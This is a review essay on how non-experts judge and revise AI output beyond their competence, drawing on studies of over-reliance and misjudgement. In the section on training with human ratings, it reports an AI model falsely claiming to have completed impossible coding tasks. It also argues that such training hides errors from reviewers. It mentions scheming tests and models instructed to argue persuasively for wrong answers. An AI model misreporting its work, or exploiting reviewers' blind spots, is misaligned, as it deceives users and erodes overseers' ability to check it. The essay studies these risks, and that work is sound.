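# How novice users evaluate and revise AI output beyond their own competence

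## When is AI output beyond its user's competence?

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code, images and data analyses from instructions in ordinary language, so people can ask for work they could not have done themselves. A designer can ask for a statistical analysis, a shop owner for a contract review, or an engineer for a magazine article. The output usually looks finished, but the person who asked for it may lack the knowledge to judge whether it is good.

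A novice here is someone who lacks the knowledge to do a given task well unaided, whatever their skill elsewhere. A surgeon, for example, is a novice at tax law. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a think-aloud study, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave one data-science assignment to 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and defined each person's expertise relative to that assignment. The competence gap is the difference between what a task requires and what its user knows, when the AI's output meets or appears to meet that requirement. Much of the difficulty comes from output that only appears to meet it, since a novice would throw away output that was visibly poor.

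### Producing, evaluating and revising

Producing work, evaluating it, and improving it are separate abilities, although they are easy to mistake for one because trained people develop them together. Most diners can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook it, and many wouldn't know how to fix it. When an AI system produces the work, the user still has to evaluate and revise it with the knowledge they already have. Ma and colleagues separated these abilities by adding two exercises that participants did without AI, one on improving a plan and one on evaluating a finished analysis, so that the AI's skill at producing work could not make up for a participant's lack of skill.

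Education researchers use the term "evaluative judgement" for the ability to judge the quality of one's own or others' work. *Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai et al., 2018) proposed it as a goal of higher education, and *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman et al., 2024) applied the idea to AI. A person needs an idea of what makes a given kind of work good and must be able to apply it to a particular piece. What counts as good depends on the setting. Good computer code meets its requirements efficiently and perhaps elegantly, while a good philosophy essay argues something original and answers objections. Beginners tend to work through a list of criteria, while experts judge the work as a whole and often cannot explain what they are responding to.

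Bearman and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an AI for a sonnet for a coworker's birthday. The AI can handle the rhyme and metre, and the person can decide whether the poem works even if they have never written verse. They also mention a student who examines an academic paper without realising that it has fatal flaws. Rereading the paper will not help much if the student does not know what a fatal flaw looks like.

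How much a user must know to judge AI output is partly an empirical question. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 studies of research done with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The competency that came up most often was domain expertise combined with oversight of the output, and the review describes knowing the subject as a prerequisite for meaningful criticism. The review tallies the competencies that researchers consider necessary, but it does not compare people with and without subject knowledge.

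### Correctness and fitness

Suppose a landlord has kept a tenant's deposit, and the tenant asks an AI for a letter demanding it back. The tenant can check the address, the dates and the sum, and can tell whether the tone is harsher than they want. But the draft also cites a rule that required the landlord to return the money within a fixed time. The tenant cannot tell whether that rule exists, whether it covers their kind of tenancy, or whether they have to do something else before they can invoke it.

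Output is correct if it contains no errors, so a correct letter gets its sums right and accurately states rules that exist. Output is fit if it suits its purpose and setting. A letter can be correct in every line and still unfit, for example because it threatens a lawsuit when the tenant hopes to go on living there. Laypeople can check some matters of correctness themselves but may need a specialist to judge some matters of fitness. The tenant can check the letter's dates, for instance, but may have no idea whether sending a letter is the right step at all.

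Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, applied the distinction to interventions that first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney reported making in AI output. They counted perceived factual, logical, technical and formatting errors as correctness problems. Fitness problems covered output that was too generic, too complex, incomplete or out of line with the project. Of the 172 interventions, 74.4% involved a fitness problem and 16.9% a correctness problem. These figures include only problems that students noticed, so the small share of correctness problems is little evidence of how many errors the output contained.

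Fitness can also depend on unstated requirements. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5, a model made by Anthropic, write programs that answer questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The instructions for a first run did not specify how to label the entries in a ranking or in what form to give the units, so the automatic checker marked some programs wrong even though they returned the right figures in the right order. This omission lowered the measured success rate in one condition by 23.4 percentage points. Specialists who commission work will often know to state such requirements, but novices may not know that they exist.

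### When failure shows

Anyone can recognize some bad output immediately, such as a program that crashes or a spreadsheet full of error codes, even if they cannot say what is wrong with it.

Other failures show up later. A business plan fails when customers do not come, after the money has been spent. Software can work for months before an attacker exploits a flaw in it. This is a particular danger in vibe coding, in which people build software by describing what they want and largely leave the code alone. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which tests AI systems on features that human developers had built insecurely, assumes that vibe coders are typically unaware of security risks when they make their requests. In some trades, the later failure is an accident. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, describes a calculator for construction sites that runs and returns a number but underestimates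 the clearance a worker needs for a fall, making an unsafe arrangement look safe.

Uddin had three AI models write 450 such safety programs, from prompts written as if by safety managers, foremen and workers. About 85% of the programs ran. Of those that ran, about 45% gave mathematically wrong results or broke the safety rules. Another AI model wrote the prompts, and newer models have since replaced the three that Uddin tested, so the percentage is a poor guide to current systems, but newer models still write programs that run but are wrong.

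Some failures may never show. Someone can put a number from a flawed statistical analysis into a report, and others can act on it, without anyone discovering the mistake. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products that buyers cannot judge even after using them. Necula's full experiment gives an idea of how often AI-written programs run but produce wrong answers. Typical tasks asked for the gap between women's and men's unemployment rates, or for household consumption as a share of GDP. When the model received only the task, 64.8% of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer. In the best condition, in which it also had a description of the dataset and up to three attempts, the share was 20.7%. Necula had switched off the model's extended reasoning, which may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

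The same experiment shows that checking whether a program runs, the test a non-programmer would naturally apply, is a weak one. In one condition the model received an error report after each failed attempt and could try again. Every program eventually ran, but 21 of 90 were still wrong. In another condition the model received only the original request again, without being told what had failed, and produced the same number of right answers. An error report helps with the mechanics of the code, but it seldom reveals that the program has counted the whole population instead of the labour force.

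Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, found much the same in DS-STAR, an AI system for data analysis that already checks its work repeatedly. Of 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (69.8%) had delivered a wrong result that looked normal, with no sign of failure. One task was to set two top-five rankings side by side, but the system paired every entry in one with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

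Anyone who realizes that two lists of five should make five rows will catch that error. When a failure becomes apparent therefore depends on the user as well as the task, and an error that a novice would never discover may be obvious to a specialist. Human reviewers can miss errors too. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers found analysis code that ran without error but computed the wrong quantity, a problem the human reviewers had not raised. The AI reviewers also found an analysis of stock-market data that assumed 365 trading days in a year, when there are about 252.

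Nobody knows how many such errors go undiscovered. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues silent failures in one working AI system, but it includes only those that someone eventually noticed.

### How common such use is

Ma and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which 16.8% of work-related ChatGPT messages involved tasks from outside the user's own occupation. The study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), analysed a random sample of more than 800,000 such messages from American users in eight occupation groups, including design, finance, law and sales. It used a model to match each message to an activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and compared the result with the user's stated job. Tasks common to many jobs, such as writing emails, made up 61.5% of the messages, and tasks from the user's own occupation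 made up 21.8%. Without the common tasks, the share from outside the user's occupation rises to 43.5%, and it reaches 75% among designers and 77% among people who work in customer experience.

OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a small-business owner who reviews a contract without help. Workspace size seems to matter a little. Among users with a typical volume of messages, 18.9% of messages crossed occupations in the smallest workspaces and 16.3% in the largest. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may have no specialist to turn to.

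The 16.8% is a share of messages, so it does not directly measure hours, finished projects or people. Chin and Richmond did not observe how good the output was, or whether the user could have done the task without AI. Some users may be competent at work outside their occupation, such as a designer who asks for advertising copy but could write it well. People can also lack competence at tasks within their own job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point to experienced developers who rely too heavily on AI when they work in a programming language that is new to them. The figure could therefore overstate or understate novice use, though it is hard to reconcile with the idea that such use is rare.

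Two looser measures point the same way. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) studied users of the AI company Perplexity and found that 59% of requests to its Computer product fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of requests to its search product. The study inferred each user's occupation from their earlier searches, which may explain part of the difference, since searches would then be more likely to match that occupation. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), 36.9% of software developers' responses described work that AI had made feasible. That category includes both people who had lacked the skill and people who hadn't found the work worth the effort.

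### From doing the work to approving it

Perplexity's Computer is an agent, an AI system that carries out many steps by itself towards a goal. A novice who uses a chatbot for an analysis asks how to begin, tries the suggestion, reports the result and asks what to do next. They may understand little of the analysis, but they see each stage. A novice who uses an agent describes the outcome they want and receives a finished file. The agent chooses which data to use, what to leave out and how to define what it measures. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a move from consultation to delegation.

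Yang and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of agent and search sessions that opened with nearly identical requests. The agent worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, and the search product for 33 seconds. With the agent, users' later messages were less often instructions for the next step and more often attempts to check or extend the result.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this turns the user into an approver, a job that is harder than it sounds. Approving a step responsibly requires assessing it as an expert in the task would, while keeping track of the agent's plan and past actions. Agents generate material faster than people can review it, and their repeated permission requests cause approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about how this work affects people's attention and skill. Novices may also not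 know whether a step is the right one, even when they are alert.

Yang and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that agents let people branch out into tasks whose output takes a lot of work to produce but is relatively easy to verify. If people do choose tasks this way, novices will mostly work on tasks where a competence gap does little harm. The evidence for this is thin. Users showed clear dissatisfaction after 1.3% of requests to the agent and 2.9% of requests to the search product, but people who cannot see an error have no reason to be dissatisfied with it. The estimate that the agent cuts the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36 also depends on assuming ten minutes of human oversight, which is plenty for checking the dates in the tenant's letter but may be no use for checking the legal rule.

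When people approve work they could not have done themselves, three questions arise. Can novices judge such work, and what can they rely on when they can't? Whose work is it if the person who puts their name to it neither made it nor can vouch for it? And can a novice share work with a more capable system, or does the novice only delegate it and receive the result?

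## Why is it hard to judge work you could not have done yourself?

The tenant with the AI-written letter cannot tell whether the rule it cites applies to them, because finding out takes much the same legal knowledge as writing the letter. A lot of work is like this, and people who lack the knowledge to judge it tend to go by how it looks, which can mislead them. Because they did not do the work themselves, they have little idea where it might be weak. The way developers train AI systems may also make the remaining errors harder to spot.

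### Judging draws on the same knowledge as doing

The psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that, in many fields, doing something well takes the same skills as recognising when someone else has done it well. People who do not know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and overlook other people's grammatical errors. Kruger and Dunning called this a "dual burden".

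Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, and asked them to estimate how well they had done. In one logic test, the weakest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. This pattern is now known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Two of their lesser-known experiments matter more here because they are about telling good answers from bad ones.

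In one study, Kruger and Dunning invited the best and worst scorers on a grammar test back a few weeks later and asked them to grade five other students' tests. The correlation between their grades and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the best scorers and 0.37 for the worst, where 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. On a test of 20 questions, the worst scorers were off by about 3.5 questions per test and the best scorers by about 1.8. Only 36 students took part, and even the worst scorers had some idea of which tests were better.

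The other experiment used logic puzzles in which students had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The weakest quarter of the 140 students solved an average of 0.3 of the ten puzzles but thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then received a ten-minute lesson in this kind of reasoning, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students marked their own earlier answers right or wrong. Within the weakest quarter, those who took the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers accurately, compared with 3.5 for those who did not. Because the lesson was assigned at random, this is good evidence that knowledge itself improves judgement. However, a single type of puzzle is much quicker to teach than statistics or tax law.

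Critics have mostly attacked the finding that the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean. Test scores depend on luck as well as skill, so the lowest scorers include people who were unlucky, and their estimates will tend to be higher than their scores. People also tend to rate themselves above average whatever their ability. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, give the example of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about Covid-19. The weakest quarter got about 35% right and the strongest about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at around 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from the ratings makes the weakest seem to have the least insight, even though the ratings were unrelated to what people knew. Kruger and Dunning's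 logic results look rather similar. The weakest quarter got 9.6 questions right and estimated 14.2, while the strongest got 16.9 right and estimated 14.0.

Kruger and Dunning anticipated the point about regression. They argued that regression alone should make the strongest and weakest students about equally wrong, whereas the weakest were nearly four times as far off. They also pointed out that the lesson changed students' estimates of how they had done on a test they had already taken. A general habit of optimistic guessing could explain why the weakest students were further off, but not why the lesson changed the estimates.

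A better method is to ask people how confident they are in each answer. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, did this with 151 current and former university students, who solved 90 visual puzzles. To limit regression to the mean, the researchers measured each person's skill on a separate set of puzzles. People who were worse at the puzzles were also worse at telling which of their answers were right. But this contributed little to the Dunning–Kruger pattern, which came overwhelmingly from the scores themselves, and the researchers concluded that the dual-burden account was wrong. They also found that weaker solvers used the information they had as well as stronger solvers did, but they had less of it. This suggests that telling novices to reflect harder will not help much.

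Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each. They compared a mathematical model in which everyone is equally likely to misjudge whether an answer is right with one in which low scorers are more likely to misjudge it. The second model fit the data better, but the difference between low and high scorers was modest. In the best fit for logic, someone who got every question wrong would misjudge half of their answers, no better than chance, and someone with a perfect score would still misjudge 35%. Jansen and colleagues inferred these rates from people's guesses at their total scores, which are less direct evidence than judgements of single answers would be.

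People who know less about a task are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This part of Kruger and Dunning's argument has held up, and it is the part most relevant to AI output. Whether these people also overrate their own judgement is a separate question. In most of this research, people judge their own answers, so the small grammar-grading experiment is the closest to what a novice does with an AI's work.

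### Surface cues

People who cannot judge the substance of a piece of work still have to decide whether to use it, so they rely on its surface features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became less able to recognise errors in chatbots' answers as the answers became more plausible and fluent. The study describes tone, fluency and length as shortcuts people use to recognise expertise.

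With human work, these shortcuts are often reasonable. Someone who can write ten pages of fluent legal prose has probably studied law, and someone who is bluffing tends to run out of vocabulary. But AI systems can write fluently about almost anything, whether or not they have it right, so their fluency doesn't show that they know the subject. If the tenant's letter cites a rule that does not exist, that sentence will sound as lawyerly as the rest.

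Length has a similar effect. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The multiple-choice answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now very old models, but there is little reason to think readers have changed as much.

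The speed of AI output may also make it harder to judge. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2024) reviews psychological research on "processing fluency", the feeling that a mental task is easy. In one study it cites, people judged answers to be more correct when the answers appeared sooner after the question. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that AI systems' quick and effortless output could give users too much confidence in the output and in their own ability to evaluate it.

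Work that looks complete can also mislead novices. They can see that a business plan has a budget, a market analysis and a chart of expected sales. But they will notice that the budget leaves out a tax only if they already know the business will have to pay it.

Surface cues can also make good work look bad. A correct answer may be short and blunt, use an unfamiliar term or contradict common sense. Someone who asks an AI to draft an offer to settle a dispute might delete the words "without prejudice" because they sound odd. In English law, those words can keep the other side from using the offer as evidence in court.

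### Not knowing where the work could fail

People who do an analysis themselves remember which column had missing values, which definition they hesitated over, and which step they meant to check later. They understand how the analysis works and where it might fail. A novice who receives the same analysis from an AI sees only the result, and can't tell from it which parts are less reliable.

Specialists also have trouble judging work they did not do. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe manufacturing designers who used generative AI and could not tell whether features of a design were intentional or glitches. They also cite a study of programmers who were reluctant to review and repair AI-written code in depth and preferred to rewrite it, which a novice cannot do. Specialists also have a good idea of where to look for errors, because they have made many of the usual mistakes themselves. An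 economist who sees an unemployment rate will want to know whether the program divided by the labour force or by the whole population, while a novice has no particular reason to check that line.

Long output is even harder to judge. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research in which people settled for answers they were less sure of when a reasoning problem took longer to solve, even if they could say they did not know. Someone checking forty pages of unfamiliar material may do the same. One novice programmer said of long code suggestions that "if you do not know what you're doing, it can confuse you more".

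AI systems also make mistakes that people would not make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), calls these "alien mistakes". In one example, an AI agent doing safety research builds a test of whether another model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. The agent might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Human researchers would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Specialists therefore lose some of their advantage with AI output, because they learned where work goes wrong mostly from human errors.

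### Training on approval

Developers train many AI systems partly on people's ratings of their output. Typically, raters compare two outputs and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which outputs raters will prefer, and then train the original system to produce outputs that this model scores highly.

Training a model on human ratings works well when raters can tell which output is better. When they cannot check the work, the training rewards outputs that look right. An output with an error the raters miss will score as well as one without it, and may score higher if the error makes the answer simpler or more confident.

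Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors remaining after training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes 100 errors and raters would notice 80 of them. Training removes 60 errors, all of them noticeable. The system now makes only 40 errors, but raters would notice just 20 of them. Their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, although they are as skilled as before.

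Impossible tasks are an extreme case of this problem, because a system can appear to succeed at them only by cheating or misreporting what it did. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, and the model falsely reported completing them in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5, and the figure does not show how much of this behaviour came from training on human approval.

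The strength of the effect depends on the raters and on what else goes into the training. Specialist raters will notice more than lay raters. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward outputs that pass an automatic test. Pleasant prose does not help an output pass, although a system may find ways to game the test. For work such as business advice or interpreting research, there is often no such test, and novices badly need help with this kind of work.

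### When checking is easier than making

This argument may seem too strong, because people constantly judge things they could not have made. Diners judge soup they could not have cooked, and someone who cannot solve the equation x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0 can still confirm that 3 is a solution, because 27 − 54 + 33 − 6 = 0. If checking is usually this much easier than making, novices can let an AI do the work and check it themselves.

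Kruger and Dunning accepted part of this argument. They wrote that basketball coaches may understand the game very well but be unable to dunk, and that art appraisers can evaluate calligraphy they lack the steady hand to produce. These people have the relevant knowledge and lack only the physical skill. By the same reasoning, an art director who cannot draw is in a good position to judge AI-generated illustrations. A designer who asks AI for a statistical analysis is in a worse position because the designer lacks the knowledge needed to judge it.

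The argument also holds for work that succeeds if its user likes it. A soup is good for a diner who enjoys it, and much the same is true of a birthday poem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can judge some things reliably without being able to state the criteria, such as whether a picture contains a bus, and they include writing in this group. Other judgements, such as what a body of research implies, can be too hard even for experts. Between these are tasks that a specialist can check easily and a non-specialist cannot, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest using them to test methods that help non-experts supervise AI.

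Finally, the argument applies when a test takes less knowledge than the work itself, as with the equation. The novice has to know that the test exists and what it leaves out. Putting 3 into the equation shows that 3 is a solution, but 1 and 2 are also solutions, so anyone who needed all of them would have accepted an incomplete answer. Tasting a soup does not show that the cook left it out overnight. Running a program shows that it runs, but many programs in Necula's experiment with European statistics ran and still gave the wrong figure. A formal proof checker verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but someone still has to confirm that the proof is of the right statement.

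Rejecting work is also easier than accepting it. One wrong figure may be enough to send a report back, but accepting the report means believing that it has no serious errors. If a novice finds none, that is reassuring only to the extent that they would have noticed one.

### A worked example

The value of a review depends on the reviewer's catch rate (the share of flawed outputs they recognise as flawed) and false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs they wrongly judge to be flawed). A simple example with hypothetical numbers can illustrate this.

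Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed. A specialist catches 80% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. A novice catches 30% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 15% of the sound ones.

| | Specialist | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected (of 20) | 16 | 6 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | 4 | 12 |
| Outputs accepted | 80 | 82 |
| Flawed outputs among those accepted | 4 (5%) | 14 (17%) |

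Before the review, each output had a 20% chance of being flawed. That chance falls to 5% if the specialist approves the output, but only to 17% if the novice does. The novice also rejects 12 sound outputs along with 6 flawed ones.

Now suppose that the reviewers revise the outputs they object to instead of rejecting them. Assume that they fix every flawed output they change and spoil every sound one, and that a correction gains as much as a needless change loses. If p is the share of outputs that are flawed, revision does more good than harm when

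p × catch rate > (1 − p) × false-alarm rate,

which is the same as

p / (1 − p) > false-alarm rate / catch rate.

For the specialist, the right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.80, or 0.0625, so revision does more good than harm when more than about 6% of outputs are flawed. For the novice it is 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5, so more than a third of outputs must be flawed. (For someone who objected at random, the threshold would be one half.) If 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, the specialist makes 16 corrections and 4 needless changes. The novice makes 6 corrections and 12 needless changes, and would have done better to change nothing.

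Real people can do as badly as the hypothetical novice. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals in fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 of GPT-5's answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. The researchers had planted an error in the conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch without specialist knowledge. The estimated catch rate was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones, with false-alarm rates between 19% and 29%. At those rates, revising the answers they flagged would do more good than harm only if more than about 54% of short answers, 26% of medium ones or 40% of long ones were flawed. The advantage of medium length may not replicate, because splitting seven flawed answers among three lengths leaves only a few questions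 for each catch rate. The study also did not select participants as novices, and people may do better or worse with other kinds of work.

The break-even condition implies that a novice's changes become more likely to do harm as AI systems improve. When 40 of 100 outputs are flawed, the hypothetical novice makes 12 corrections and 9 needless changes, a small net gain. When only 10 are flawed, the same novice makes 3 corrections and 13 or 14 needless changes. The specialist still achieves a net gain with 10 flawed outputs, but does slightly more harm than good with 5.

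This assumes that the two rates stay the same. The false-alarm rate might fall if novices learn to leave good output alone. But if the obvious errors disappear first, which is likely if the argument about training on approval is right, the catch rate will fall as well, and the break-even share will rise. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the novice can fix every flaw they catch. If only half of their corrections work, the break-even share rises from one third to one half.

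High stakes can still make revising worthwhile when flaws are rare. If fixing a flaw does ten times as much good as a needless change does harm, the novice breaks even when only about 5% of outputs are flawed. An error in a calculator for fall clearance on a building site could kill someone, whereas a false alarm might take up an afternoon if the foreman asks an engineer. The false alarm could do far more harm if the foreman rewrites a correct formula.

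A person also catches some types of flaw more often than others. The tenant can judge the letter's tone and dates well but not its law. They can therefore still improve the letter by softening its tone long after AI has become good enough that they should leave the legal paragraph alone.

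## Do people notice when they cannot judge?

The tenant with the AI-written letter should leave its legal paragraph alone, but this advice only helps tenants who realise they can't judge the law. Those who realise this can take the letter to someone who knows housing law. In recent experiments, people shown an AI's answer rarely admitted that they did not know, and they often misjudged how well they were doing. It is harder to say whether they were being unreasonable, because AI is often right.

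### Saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to make them up. The experiments used Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

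In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved from it. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, the researchers also scored the answers and paid half of the participants for accuracy. A right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, as AI summaries now do in many search results.

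| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 people, AI on request, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Same, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 843 people, AI on request, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Same, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 853 people, AI shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
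| Same, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants were also much more confident with AI, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 without it.

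Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. People asked for the AI's advice a little less often, and the accuracy of those with AI rose by five to seven percentage points. But they still rarely said "I don't know". In the experiment with 843 people, the researchers reminded paid participants of the rule at every question. At the rates in the table, those with AI would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents.

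Because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, these experiments show how wrong advice affects people but not how often AI gives it. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, although all three got the question about the vehicle wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

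In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly controlled whether a chatbot answered reasoning questions correctly. Faulty answers lowered accuracy even when people earned money for being right. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, that people consulted the chatbot more than half of the time. When it gave a wrong answer, they adopted it over 80% of the time.

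### Estimating one's own score

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) found that people using ChatGPT overestimated, on average, how many problems they had solved. They gave 246 people 20 logical-reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test and a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, which participants had to message at least once per problem. On average, participants solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5.

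Dolan (2025) reported this in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* as evidence that AI may distort people's ability to assess their performance. The second experiment gives little support for that reading. Its 452 participants were offered a bonus for accurate estimates, and one group worked without AI. The group with AI solved an average of 13.3 problems and estimated 17.1, while the group without AI solved 9.7 and estimated 13.6, so both overestimated their scores by nearly four problems.

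The two groups were also about equally poor at sensing which of their answers were right, even though AI raised people's scores. Given one right and one wrong answer by the same person, the chance that the person was more confident in the right one was about 62% with AI and 61% without, compared with 50% for guessing.

The people using AI seem to have overrated ChatGPT as much as themselves. After the first experiment, they guessed that it would have solved roughly 17 or 18 of the 20 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Most said they relied on it heavily. Someone who copies answers from a system they believe gets 17 right would estimate their own score at about 17.

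Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with higher AI literacy judged their own scores less accurately, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between technical understanding of AI and overestimation was about 0.2 in both experiments, which accounts for around 4% of the variation between people. Other parts of AI literacy, such as being able to appraise AI critically, had even weaker correlations with overestimation. Participants also rated their own literacy, so the correlation could arise because some people rate their abilities highly in general.

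Low scorers usually overestimate themselves the most, as in Kruger and Dunning's experiments. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that this pattern disappears when people use AI. They used a statistical model to separate a general tendency to guess too high from the extra misjudgement that comes with low skill, and found this extra misjudgement only among people working without AI. In the raw scores, however, low scorers still overestimated themselves more. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by about 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by about 1.7.

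A score achieved with ChatGPT is also a poor measure of the person's own skill. Many participants scored close to ChatGPT, and the researchers did not measure how the same people would have done alone. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether the least skilled users are the most overconfident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) interprets the results as a weakening of the link between performance and self-assessment. Novices can now judge themselves by output that looks expert, but part of the competence behind it comes from the system.

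GPT-4o is an old model, and the size of the overestimate depends on how good the model is. If a newer one solved 19 of the 20 problems, someone who copied its answers and guessed 17 would be underestimating. Newer research also does not always find overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their scores on a final test by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of six on average. The groups with and without AI did not differ significantly. Predicting a test score is a different task from judging finished work, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that using AI does not always lead to overestimation.

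### Trusting an assistant that keeps being wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant after it has misled them a few times. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

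When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser's record affected whether they accepted its answers. In the fifth conversation, 95% accepted the answer of an adviser that had been right every time, and 61% accepted the answer of one that had been wrong every time. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

In that experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. A later experiment used the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the adviser argue for a wrong answer. With feedback, the previously reliable adviser talked 67% of people out of their correct answer, and the consistently wrong adviser 21%. Without feedback, the reliable adviser changed the answers of 38% and the consistently wrong one 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.

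In an experiment with AI and human advisers, participants' trust in the AI was high from the start. When they disagreed with it in their first conversation, they switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. A good track record added little to their trust in the AI, but a bad one reduced it if participants got feedback.

People sometimes sensed that an adviser was wrong. Without feedback, they judged that the consistently wrong adviser was wrong more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they accepted both advisers' final answers equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer to one question but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

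Across the experiments, AI advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but only with people who were already confident. The advantage was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% sure. Novices asking about an unfamiliar subject are likely to be unsure, so a false answer would probably persuade them about as well as a true one. Participants who rated themselves as more expert answered more questions correctly, but they were no better at resisting persuasion. Few participants claimed advanced knowledge, so this is weak evidence about real specialists.

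The percentages are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade participants and did not pay them for being right. But everyday users rarely get prompt and authoritative feedback. The tenant may find out that the letter cites a nonexistent rule only if the landlord looks it up.

### When deferring makes sense

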